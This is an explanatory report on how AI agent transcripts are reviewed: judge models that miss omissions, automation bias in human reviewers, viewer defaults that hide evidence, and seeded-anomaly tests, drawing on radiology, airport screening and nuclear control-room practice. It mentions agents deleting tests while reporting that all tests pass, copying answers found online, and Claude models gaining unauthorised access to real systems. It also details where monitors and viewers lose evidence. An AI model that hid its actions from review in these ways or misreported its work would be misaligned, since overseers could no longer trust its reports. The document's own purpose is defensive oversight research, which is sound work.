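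One study tested eight simple judge designs, which varied in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how many times it was asked. The main measure was how often a judge rated the faulty copy below the sound one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when content had been added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it had been omitted.

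The likely reason is that the judge can look up an invented statement in the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to look up. Rewording the instructions, taking eight votes and having software rewrite the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A multi-step version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A single-request version caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost when each consultation has one note. Both versions did poorly when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

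The eight designs ran without written reasoning to keep costs typical, and the single-request version became useful only when the model was allowed to reason. One design also did better with a model from another family, catching about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms. More expensive judges may therefore catch more omissions than the headline figures show.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, between a quarter and a third of each. If so, human reviewers could usefully complement a model judge, provided they still check the outputs it passes.

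### What a reviewer inherits from a verdict

A reviewer who sees only "pass" relies on every choice behind it, including what the judge had to look for, which records it could read and what threshold it used. For example, the instructions for one of the judges Fox and colleagues tested, which their own company uses, include the line "omissions are NOT errors", and a reviewer could not guess that from a pass mark.

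The verdict may also carry very little information. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 notes omit something important. The detection and false-alarm rates from the study then give:

| Judge | Notes flagged | Notes passed | Passed notes with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the designs that gave a score | 69 | 931 | 19.7% |
| Fact list, several steps | 71 | 929 | 16.2% |
| Fact list, single request | 123 | 877 | 14.4% |

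A pass from the first judge lowers the chance of an omission only from 20% to 19.7%, so it should give reviewers almost no reassurance, but it would look the same on the screen as a pass from a good judge.

Our coding agent would probably benefit from the same blind spot. If the agent ends by reporting that all tests pass but doesn't mention the deleted test, a judge that checks each claim against the transcript will find the claim true. A judge would be more likely to catch the omission if it first listed every change the agent made to the tests and then checked whether the closing message disclosed each one.

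The mammography figures give a rough idea of what a person can add. Of every 100 detectable cancers in cases that the software left unmarked, readers without prompts would recall 54, readers with prompts would recall 33, and someone who saw only the software's verdict would recall none.

### Holding the verdict back

An obvious remedy is to make reviewers decide for themselves before they see the verdict. Asking them to do so is probably not enough, since Alberdi's readers were already told to look at the films before the prompts. The software would have to withhold the verdict until reviewers had made their own decision.

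Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with students she trained to spot cancers in mammograms. One image in ten contained a cancer. The students missed 29% of the cancers when prompts appeared with the image, but 21% when prompts appeared only after they had given a first answer, which they could then change. False alarms did not rise significantly.

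The delay helped when the software had marked the wrong place, but made no significant difference when it had marked nothing. The second case matters most if reviewers treat the absence of a mark as clearance. Some of the benefit may also come from the design of the task, because students had to say only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Kunar suspects that students who saw a late prompt assumed the software had found something they had missed. If so, a mark in the wrong place led them to change their answer to the right one. Their second look lasted only about half a second, which is too short for a proper search.

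However, when the software marked the cancer correctly, students missed more cancers with the delay (11%) than without it (6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the software marks cancers correctly. In the experiment it did so for 60% of them. On Kunar's figures, showing the prompts immediately would have led to fewer misses overall if the software had correctly marked more than about 75% to 85% of the cancers, depending on how she averaged the miss rates.

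Making the verdict optional did not work well. Students who could choose whether to see the prompts viewed them for only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the prompts appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%), but raised far fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

In actual screening, adding a late machine opinion can catch more cancers but also create more work. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), software assessed cases that two radiologists also read, and it found ten cancers in addition to their 105. With the software as a third reader, 2,264 cases had at least one positive assessment and needed discussion. Replacing one of the radiologists with the software would have reduced that number to 1,848, but four or five of the cancers would have been missed. Finding each of those cancers therefore took roughly 80 to 100 extra discussions,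 plus the extra radiologist's time.

Software can also look for what a person overlooked. *Beyond the First Read* (2025) tested a system that checks a chest X-ray after the radiologist has marked it. Judging by the published scores, the system found about 77% of the simulated oversights, but 56% of its referrals were false. Because its results appear only after the radiologist has finished, a missing flag can't make the first reading less careful unless radiologists come to rely on the later check. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who knew that prompts would follow covered less of the image in their first search.

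### Showing the evidence and the gaps

A second remedy is to show the reasons for a verdict. The several-step judge in the omission study identifies the missing fact and rates how serious the gap is, so a reviewer can check the flag against the transcript. It disagreed with the best of the simple designs on ten notes, and a doctor who did not know which verdict came from which judge agreed with the several-step judge on all ten. However, the doctor was one of the researchers. The judge also raises false alarms, which take time to check. Showing evidence helps mainly with flags, because the equivalent for a pass would be a list of everything the judge looked for, and few reviewers would read it all. The list could also mislead reviewers if it came from the agent's own account. In the Magentic-UI study, green ticks based on the agent's account went with greater confidence in wrong answers.

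Dissanayake and colleagues suggest a third approach, pointing out what the checks did not cover. They did not test it, but their experiment hints that the notice should name specific gaps. When participants missed a defect, they were usually still confident, despite a general warning that the checks were limited. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tested that requirement, and found the defect. The brain-scan study also found a large benefit from telling people exactly what to look for. So a line such as "Not checked: whether the agent changed or deleted tests" would probably work better than a notice that automated checks may be incomplete.

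Software can also withhold a verdict when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians on cases that the AI got wrong. The clinicians were 63% accurate on their own, 53% accurate when they saw the AI's wrong answers and 62% accurate when the system withheld its low-confidence answers. But withholding answers also led them to miss more of the conditions that patients actually had. That could be a problem for safety review, where missing a real problem is usually worse than raising a false alarm. A viewer that withholds a verdict on a run should label the run "needs review", because reviewers may otherwise read the blank as a pass.

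## Inspecting an oversight tool's settings

An auditor with a copy of the tool, its settings files and some transcripts can find blanks that look like passes, lists that open on failures, and folded lines that show only a count. This requires no test subjects and covers the first four of the six stages between an event and a correct judgement: capture, storage, selection and display. Only tests with people can show whether reviewers notice what reaches the screen.

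### Listing the defaults

The first step is to list every default that affects whether an event reaches the reviewer. Each entry gives the current value, what it leaves out, who set it, when and why. Some entries for Inspect, based on the UK AI Security Institute's guide to the viewer, might begin like this:

| Default | Stage | What it leaves out | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts keep status messages at info level and above | Storage | Debug, trace and http messages | Whoever launches the test |
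| The viewer reads the log folder configured where someone starts it | Selection | Logs saved in other folders | Whoever starts the viewer |
| A published copy of the viewer opens on the first log | Selection | Every other log, until the reviewer picks one | Whoever shares the link, by naming a log in it |

The auditor can't complete the list from the manual alone, because Inspect can take its log levels from environment variables, which people often keep in a file called .env. If a colleague raised the transcript level to "warning" a year ago, every later transcript lacks the search queries that a tool logged at info level, and a reviewer may never open the file that contains this setting. The auditor therefore has to check the installation that reviewers use and keep screenshots of it.

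The reasons for a setting are often the hardest part to find. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It discovered the difference from transcripts the others had posted, because the test's documentation didn't specify a clear preferred configuration. If nobody can say why a default exists, the auditor should write "unknown" so the team knows that no one is defending it.

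### Following an event to the screen

In the second step, the auditor picks events from the raw record and tries to reach each one from the default view, counting the clicks. The raw record should include a source other than the transcript, such as a network log, or the auditor will never pick an event that the transcript omits.

The choice of events matters because it is easy to pick ones that the tool handles well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) warns against testing control rooms mostly with scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or expected to go well. For a transcript viewer, the auditor should include events from passing runs, very short runs, interrupted runs and the work of subagents.

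In a hypothetical test, an agent passes 60 runs and fails 40. In one of the passing runs, it uses a search tool, opens a page containing the solution and copies the answer. The viewer opens on failed runs, folds tool calls into lines such as "Used 4 tools" and omits low-level network messages.

| Stage | Default | What happens to the evidence | Change that would fix this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
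| Capture | The software logs tool calls and network requests | Both are available | None needed |
| Storage | The transcript omits low-level network messages | The network message is gone, but the tool call still gives the page's address | Keep network messages in future runs |
| Selection | The list opens on failed runs | **Lost here:** the run passed, so it isn't on the list | Also list passes that used the web |
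| Display | Tool calls open folded | The address is inside a fold | Print the address on the folded line |

Changing the opening filter would put the run back in the reviewer's list. Unfolding the tool calls or keeping the network messages would not, because the list would still show only the 40 failures. The filter could add just the passing runs that used the web, rather than all 60 passes. If there were 12 of these, the list would grow to 52 runs, and a label such as "passed, used the web" would give the reviewer a reason to unfold the tool calls.

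Under the original settings, the reviewer needs three clicks to see the lookup: one to clear the filter, one to open the run and one to unfold the tool calls. The new filter reduces this to two, but it does much more than save one click, because nothing on the original screen gave the reviewer a reason to make any of those clicks for this run. The auditor should therefore note next to each click what would prompt a reviewer to make it.

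A slightly different event can be lost at a different stage, when the transcript is saved. Suppose the agent had run a ready-made program that fetched the page by itself. The tool call might then show only the program's name, leaving the network message as the only evidence of the fetch. That message wouldn't be saved, so no change to the viewer could recover it. Inspect has an option to keep HTTP-level messages in later transcripts, but these come from the software that runs the test, so they probably wouldn't cover a program running inside the agent's isolated environment. Recording that program's traffic would take a separate network monitor.

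### Replaying past incidents

The third step uses incidents that people have already investigated. The auditor opens the original logs in the default view and checks whether the decisive evidence appears. It helps to write down what that evidence was before opening the tool, since someone who knows the outcome can easily mistake a vague hint for a clear warning.

A replay is only possible if someone kept the logs. SWE-bench's maintainers host the logs of runs submitted to its leaderboard. CAISI notes that after people discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, community members used those logs to assess how much the loophole had affected the results. An auditor could also use them to check whether a viewer shows an agent looking up a solution this way.

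The theft of METR's credits shows why the auditor should use an ordinary reviewer's account. An administrator replaying the incident might see the requests that providers had rejected and approve the dashboard, even though it did not show those requests to every user.

Replays are seriously biased because they include only problems that someone discovered, often with the same tool. A viewer that passes every replay may be good only at showing the kinds of problem it has always shown. Incidents discovered some other way are more informative. For example, network monitoring gave the first warning of the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, so a replay could show whether someone reading the transcripts would have seen the same actions. Other organisations' incidents are also useful. NUREG-0711 similarly calls for plant designers to study problems in earlier and closely related designs,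 and to interview the people who worked with them.

### How the nuclear regulator reviews control rooms

Two NRC documents provide a model for the first two steps. The NRC first published its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, or NUREG-0700, in 1981, after the Three Mile Island accident, to help plants find and correct faults in their control rooms. The current edition, by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), has 15 sections on subjects such as displays, alarms, automation and degraded equipment. The guidelines describe features that a reviewer can check by inspection. One is a standard screen layout, with alarms and messages in the same place on every display. The alarm section covers choosing thresholds and filtering alarms. According to the 2020 edition, the criteria are not requirements, so a reviewer can accept a design that departs from them.

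NUREG-0711 explains how to use these guidelines. The plant's designers first make an inventory of the displays and controls that staff need in a sample of situations, including pictures of the screens. They compare this inventory with an analysis of the operators' tasks and record a discrepancy if something necessary is missing, if a display lacks the range or precision a task needs, or if a display serves no task. Next, they compare the displays with the guidelines. A display meets a guideline only if it complies in every instance. After the designers have dealt with the significant faults from these checks, crews try out the whole system in a simulator.

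The designers can leave a discrepancy uncorrected, but they must document why. They must also consider whether several minor discrepancies add up to a serious problem. In the web-search example, a team might reasonably accept the fold because reviewers can open it, and accept the missing network messages because the tool call has the address, but together the two could hide all trace of the lookup.

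The NRC's NUREG-0711 says that when a digital system replaces an older one, designers must consider how people actually used the old system, including in ways its designers never intended. When Claude Code replaced file names with counts, it removed information that developers had used to steer the agent. Under NUREG-0711, that loss would have been a discrepancy, even though the names were still available elsewhere.

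Comparing displays with tasks needs more adaptation, because it works best when designers know what operators need to see. Safety reviewers also look for behaviour that nobody has thought to list, and a tab that serves no known task may contain the only sign of it. The NRC warns that a display can look unnecessary because the task analysis was incomplete. In a transcript viewer, it is safer to move seemingly unnecessary material out of the opening view than to remove it entirely.

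Review tools also need their own guidelines. Two obvious candidates are to label each folded line with its contents and to show how many runs a list leaves out. Nuclear plants answer to an outside regulator, whereas many AI organisations would have to audit themselves. NUREG-0711 allows the designers' own organisation to test a control room with crews, but bars anyone who contributed to the design from the testing team. The same rule would make sense for an audit of a viewer.

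### Alarms that need a reason and a response

ISA-18.2, an International Society of Automation (ISA) standard, applies a narrower test to alarms in industrial plants. ISA's *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* defines an alarm as something that alerts an operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". In a process called rationalization, a plant checks every existing or proposed alarm against its written criteria. For each one that qualifies, it documents the threshold, the problem's cause and consequence, and the action the operator should take, according to a summary from the American National Standards Institute. Nicholas Sands, co-chair of the ISA committee, adds in Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms* that the action must be for the short term.

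The entry for an alert about an agent sending data through Tor might list the cause as an attempt to move data out of the test, and the response as pausing the run and reading the agent's recent actions. If a team can't say what an analyst should do about an alert, the alert probably doesn't belong in an urgent queue.

Applied strictly, though, the test would also remove some useful evidence, such as a model's failed guess at a secret string on Cybench, which needs no quick response. AI teams should therefore keep a second list of alerts to be read later, with a named reader and a deadline. Otherwise, nobody may see the alerts removed from the queue.

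Rationalization also can't reveal a missing alarm by itself, because it starts from alarms that somebody has proposed. ISA-18.2 has an earlier stage, identification, for working out which alarms a plant may need. Replayed incidents would be a good source of proposals. The UK AI Security Institute's July incident, for example, would be a reason to propose an alert for actions aimed at real people and organisations.

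### Changing a default safely

An audit goes out of date when someone changes a setting. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists alarm settings that vary between operators as a common problem in plants, and attributes this to a lack of procedures for managing change. Yokogawa's *Effective Alarm Management Planning Using ANSI/ISA-18.2* recommends regular audits and change management to keep operators from making undocumented changes. Both companies sell control systems, but the advice is sensible.

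Changing a review tool's defaults can change the number of problems found even if the models behave as before. Teams should therefore give each set of defaults a version number. The software's version number isn't enough, because an edit to a configuration file can change the view without a new release. The change log should also state what reviewers will no longer see.

Reviewers need notice inside the tool when its display changes. Claude Code's verbose mode, for example, began to show less under the same name. NUREG-0711 goes further and asks plants to train staff before they introduce a modification. It also warns that many small modifications can leave displays inconsistent and staff without enough training. Inspect had two releases within six days in October 2026, and teams won't hold a training session for each. A team could collect changes to the default view and introduce them together,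 perhaps once a month.

Each finding should come with a record of the view the reviewer used: the version of the defaults, the filters, the sort order, which steps were unfolded and how many of the runs had loaded. This record matters most when the reviewer found no problem. Suppose a team completes 600 reviews in a month and then learns that an update has been folding away file deletions. If the team can tell from its records that 140 reviews used the new view, it can repeat only those. Without the records, it has to repeat all 600 or accept that some may have missed deletions.

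Reviewers should also be able to return to the previous view. The NRC notes that leaving old equipment in place gives operators a backup while they get used to the new, but that two sets of displays create clutter and may show conflicting values. An old view should therefore have an end date. Reversing a change to capture or storage settings helps only with future runs, so it would be wise to test a leaner storage setting on copies of some runs while keeping the full records.

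All this checking could delay useful fixes, so the amount should depend on the change. NUREG-0711 lets a plant skip the test with crews if a modification makes only minor changes to people's tasks and should have little effect on workload or errors. Similarly, a team could simply log a change of colour, but repeat the tracing and replays after any change that hides, folds, reorders or discards something. Software could automate much of this by opening the same transcripts after every update and checking that the chosen events still appear. CAISI already stores its staff's judgements of transcripts to reuse when validating its scanner, and transcripts with such labels would also work here. Teams that use a vendor's tool can't control its releases, but they can often stay on the old version until they have repeated the checks.

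### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to come with "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system's provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

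Making reviewers aware of automation bias probably helps only a little, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment were often overconfident despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Article 14 doesn't mention default views, so it is unclear whether evidence three clicks away would satisfy it. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on this part of the Act, which may settle the question.

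These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the earlier start date for the Annex III rules. Systems already in use before the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

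Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't apply to most internal review tools. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so a dashboard for testing unreleased models is probably outside its scope. Article 14 would cover a viewer that a provider supplies with a high-risk system so that a customer's staff can oversee that system.

The law is less clear about AI that a company uses only in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use, but gives good reasons to think it often does. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The exemption for scientific research covers only systems that a company develops and uses solely for that purpose, so it would not cover a general assistant that also helps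 researchers.

Even if Pistillo is right, Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. An in-house system that screens job applicants would probably qualify, but an ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't. A company that uses both could therefore be legally required to give its recruiters a suitable interface for overseeing the screening system, but not to give one to the safety staff who read the coding agent's transcripts.

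## Testing reviewers with known anomalies

Reviewers can miss evidence that is on the screen, as happened with the gorilla in the lung scans. To measure what they miss, a team has to know the right answers in advance. In a seeded test, the team places known problems, called seeded anomalies, among ordinary transcripts and counts how many the reviewers report.

### Setting up the test

Suppose a team wants to know whether reviewers would find more problems if its viewer opened with tool calls unfolded. It must first choose which anomalies to plant. The anomalies should leave evidence in different places, such as the agent's messages, a tool call or the list of changed files. If all the evidence were inside tool calls, reviewers would almost certainly find more with the unfolded view, and the team would learn little about everyday review. The team can model some anomalies on past incidents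 but should invent others, since nobody has found every kind of problem.

The team then has to put the anomalies into transcripts that look real. The easiest method is to edit a finished run, but edits leave traces. If someone pastes the deletion of a test into an honest run, the test report at the end may still list 48 tests instead of 47, and a reviewer could flag the transcript because of that mismatch rather than the misbehaviour. Staging a whole run avoids this. The team gives an agent a task with a loophole, tells it to use the loophole, and afterwards removes that instruction from the transcript. The later steps will be consistent with the misbehaviour, although an agent that cheats on instruction may describe it more openly than one that cheats unprompted. Dubois and colleagues cite a ready-made source of examples, a METR dataset of natural and prompted behaviours that threaten the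 integrity of evaluations.

Planted anomalies should be about as common in a test as real problems are at work, because people miss a larger share of the things they rarely see. If one alert in 25 is real, reviewers will probably do better on a test batch in which half the transcripts are bad than they do at work.

Each reviewer then gets one of the two opening views at random. Both groups read the same transcripts, so that harder material can't make one view look worse. Reviewers should be free to change the view, since the test is about a default, and the software should log whether they do. For anomalies whose evidence is outside the default view, that log gives *k*, the share of cases in which the reviewer never leaves that view.

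For each transcript, the team records whether the reviewer reported a problem, how long the review took and how confident the reviewer was. Confidence is a poor guide to detection, but the team can use it to spot a view that makes people more confident when they are wrong. The team also has to count false alarms, or it may choose a view that only makes people report more. Someone who doesn't know which view a reviewer had should mark the reports, because it takes judgment to decide whether a vague remark such as "odd test results" counts as finding the problem. That person should also look into the apparent false alarms, since some may be real problems that nobody planted.

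It is perhaps most useful to record where each search stopped. Suppose reviewers report 12 of 20 seeded anomalies, and the click log shows that they never opened the runs containing three of the missed ones, left the decisive step folded for another three, and had the evidence on screen for the last two. Unfolding tool calls by default could then recover at most three. A different sort order might help with the unopened runs, but neither change would help with the two whose evidence was already on screen.

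Researchers have already used parts of this design. Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects but gave everyone the same interface. The Magentic-UI studies varied the interface, though each had only twelve participants.

### How many judgements a comparison needs

Twelve people are too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of anomalies that reviewers report with the old and new views, and *p̄* the average of the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs this many judgements for each view:

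*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*n* is about 93 for a rise from 50% to 70%, and almost 390 for a rise from 50% to 60%. These figures include only judgements of transcripts that contain an anomaly, so the study also needs judgements of clean transcripts. In the last Magentic-UI study, participants judged 24 wrong answers with each display. Even if those judgements had been independent, a study of that size would have had only about a 29% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%.

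They weren't independent, because each person supplied several. A careful reviewer will tend to do well on all of them, so ten judgements from one person tell the team less than one judgement from each of ten people. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of anomalies each reviewer judges and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 to 1. With an assumed ρ of 0.1:

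| Anomalies per reviewer | Judgements per view | Reviewers per view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 93 |
| 5 | 131 | 27 |
| 10 | 177 | 18 |
| 20 | 270 | 14 |
| 40 | 456 | 12 |

The team needs at least ten reviewers per view, however many anomalies each person judges. Few organisations have even that many to spare. They could instead have everyone use both views, in random order and on different batches, which removes much of the variation between people from the comparison. However, someone who gets used to unfolding steps in one view may keep doing so in the other.

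Realistic prevalence makes the test much longer. If 4% of transcripts contain an anomaly, a reviewer has to read 250 to see ten. At five minutes each, 36 reviewers would need 750 hours, nearly all of it spent on clean transcripts. The team can avoid most of this extra reading by putting the seeds into the ordinary queue, a method airports have used to test screeners for at least twenty years. Reviewers would have read most of the clean transcripts anyway, so the test adds only about 50 minutes of reading per person.

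### False threats in airport baggage

Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to ideas about radar monitoring and industrial inspection that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

Airports typically add these images to between 1% and 4% of bags. When an officer suspects a threat and presses a button, the software immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The software records each projection as a hit or a miss. Besides measuring performance, the system is supposed to make threats less rare and give officers feedback they almost never get from real threats.

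The best evidence on how far the scores can be trusted is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). It analyses about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The target was to place a false threat in 2.9% of bags.

Their first concern was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers and not from luck in which images each one got. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a rough comparison, but a score with consequences for the individual should reach at least 0.8. In the first half-year, an officer had to see 93 projections for the scores to reach 0.7. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens with *k* times as many:

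*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

Going from 0.7 to 0.8 requires a *k* of 1.71, or 159 projections. By the last half-year the requirement had doubled to 324, and most officers saw fewer than that. Average scores had risen towards the maximum, which made the officers harder to tell apart.

These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to grade individual AI reviewers. Averaged over the four years, reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 214 projections. A reviewer who reads 20 transcripts a day, 3% of them seeded, would see three seeds in a five-day week and need about 71 weeks to see 214. If AI reviewers vary about as much as airport officers do, seeds are much better suited to comparing dashboard views or tracking a whole team than to ranking its members.

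Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers found 79% of these items. An officer whose projection score was one standard deviation higher than another's had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, roughly the difference between 79% and 85%. An earlier study had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another. Projection scores therefore seem to reflect how well officers detect real items, but they were higher than scores in the covert tests, so an officer who catches 90% of projections probably won't catch 90% of real threats.

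It is less clear whether projection makes officers better at finding those threats. Buser and colleagues didn't test this. Hit rates rose over the four years, but the officers may have gained experience or learned to recognize the images, and there was no comparison group without projections. A rate of 2.9% would still count as rare in most laboratory experiments on prevalence, so projecting threats at normal rates is unlikely to solve the problem of rare targets, even if it is better than officers almost never seeing one.

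Many of the images also look fake. Officers at one airport thought about a third were unrealistic, and *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) warns that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends using a large library of representative threats and taking into account how hard each one is to see, which depends on factors such as the item's angle and the clutter in the bag. Scores were more reliable for checked baggage, where the system inserted complete images of bags packed with a threat, than for cabin baggage, where it added a threat to the image of a passenger's bag. The cabin images were also easier, which may explain part of the difference, but staff can inspect a complete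 image in advance and discard it if it looks wrong, which is another reason to stage whole runs instead of editing transcripts.

The airport's system had two other weaknesses that a review tool could avoid. It couldn't measure false alarms properly, because officers also reject bags for things like oversized bottles. Officers may also assume that a bag is safe once they learn that the threat they suspected wasn't a projection. A safety reviewer who learns that a suspicious transcript isn't a seed could easily make the same mistake, so the tool should send every such report to a second person and not let the reviewer withdraw it.

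### Estimating how many problems remain

Seeds also give a rough estimate of how many real problems reviewers have missed. If they find 12 of 20 seeds, their hit rate is 60%. If they also find 9 real problems, and real problems are as easy to find as the seeds, then

estimated real problems = 9 / (12/20) = 15

So about six anomalies remain undiscovered. The hit rate is uncertain because there were only 20 seeds. Its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, which puts the estimated total between 12 and 23.

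A bigger error arises if the seeds are too easy. Suppose reviewers find 60% of the seeds but only 30% of the real problems. Then there are about 30 real problems, and reviewers have missed 21 of them, not six. Adding more seeds of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The airport scores suggest that planted threats tend to be easier to find than real ones, so it is sensible to treat the estimate of 15 as a likely minimum.

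The mix of seeds also affects the estimate. Suppose reviewers found nine of the ten seeds with evidence in the agent's messages, but only three of the ten with evidence inside folded steps. If eight of the nine real finds were in messages and one was in a folded step, separate estimates for the two places add up to about 12 (8/0.9 + 1/0.3). If five were in messages and four in folded steps, they add up to about 19. The simple formula gives 15 in both cases. Any kind of misbehaviour that reviewers never find and nobody thought to plant has no effect on the estimate.

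When reviewers find no real problems, the formula estimates that none exist, which is too confident. The seeds still help because the team needs them to estimate how often reviewers catch a problem. If three real problems existed and reviewers had an independent 60% chance of finding each one, they would miss all three only about 6% of the time.

### Checking scanners against people

Scanners need testing too, usually against labels that people give to the same transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend running the scanner, picking transcripts from every category of its results, and having people label them without seeing the scanner's answers. For a subjective quality such as harmfulness, they advise using several labellers because people often disagree. A team also has to repeat the check whenever it changes the model behind the scanner.

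Their example is a scanner that looks for refusals in hacking challenges. On 400 samples, it picked the right one of four labels 99.0% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the model had refused at all. (The guide names GPT-5 as the model it validated but gives these scores for Sonnet 4.) F1 combines both kinds of error, and a perfect scanner scores 1:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

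These results are excellent, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and the researcher who labelled the samples was working on the scanner. After seeing the results, the team widened its definition of an indirect refusal and tested the scanner against the same validation set again. Because that set had already guided the changes, any improvement on it is likely to look larger than it would on new transcripts.

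F1 also depends heavily on how common the problem is. The monitor from the earlier example catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.94 on a validation set of 200 bad and 200 harmless transcripts, but 0.08 on the 10,000 transcripts with only ten bad ones. The monitor is the same in both cases, so a validation score means little unless the team also reports how many of the samples were bad.

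Misses are harder to measure. Dubois and colleagues advise checking some of the transcripts that the scanner didn't flag, but this hardly works for rare problems. In the example, one bad transcript remains among about 9,800 unflagged ones, and a person who reads 100 of them has a 1% chance of finding it. CAISI staff improved unclear rules by using cases where their reviewer models disagreed, but this helps only if at least one model notices something. For categories that are rare or missing, Dubois and colleagues suggest synthetic examples, which amounts to seeding.

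Past incidents can also serve as known anomalies. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which was discovered in August as staff gathered material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. The wider search found all four known incidents again, and no others of similar or worse severity.

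Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but a search with only a 47% chance of catching each one would still catch all four about 5% of the time. The incidents also came from tests that the same partner had built, so they are a poor guide to whether the search would find other kinds of incident. The first scan missed the fourth incident because its transcript wasn't among the 141,000 searched, and a seed planted in those transcripts wouldn't have exposed the gap. To test how transcripts get selected, a team has to plant seeds in the full archive before choosing which transcripts to search.

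### What can go wrong

Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year, so some could have stayed in use for years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise in scores came from familiarity. A review team could check for this by comparing results on new seeds with results on seeds the reviewer has seen before. It should also retire seeds that nearly everyone finds, because if reviewers catch 95% of the seeds with either view, the test can't show which view is better.

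Seeds can also contaminate real records. If a queue of 1,000 transcripts contains three real problems and someone adds 30 unmarked seeds, the reported rate of problems rises from 0.3% to 3.2%. Someone might shut down a working agent over an incident that never happened. At the airport, the false threat exists only on the screen. A review tool could similarly keep seeds in a separate store, mix them into the list when the reviewer opens it, and identify them after the reviewer files a report but before anyone acts on it. Mistaking a real incident for a seed is more dangerous, and staff who are used to tests may do so. Nobody should be able to close a report as a seed without checking it against the key.

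Any seeded test involves some deception. The airport's officers knew that projections were used to monitor their performance, but not which bags contained one, and reviewers deserve to be told at least as much. In a one-off test, the warning would probably make reviewers more careful than usual, so the results would overstate how much they normally notice. This matters less if seeding is permanent, because reviewers would be just as careful with real problems. Tests of live supervision should be run in a simulation, because a developer who believes a planted alert may stop valuable work.

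The scores can do harm if managers use them to punish people. EU rules require extra training for airport officers who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. Suppose ten reviewers each have a true hit rate of 70%, and a manager sends anyone who finds fewer than 12 of 20 seeded anomalies for retraining. Each reviewer has an 11% chance of falling short through bad luck, so the chance that at least one of the ten will is 70%. Reviewers can also protect themselves by reporting everything that looks slightly odd, which raises their scores but overloads whoever has to investigate.

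### What outsiders can check

A company that tests its own monitoring can also choose which results to publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

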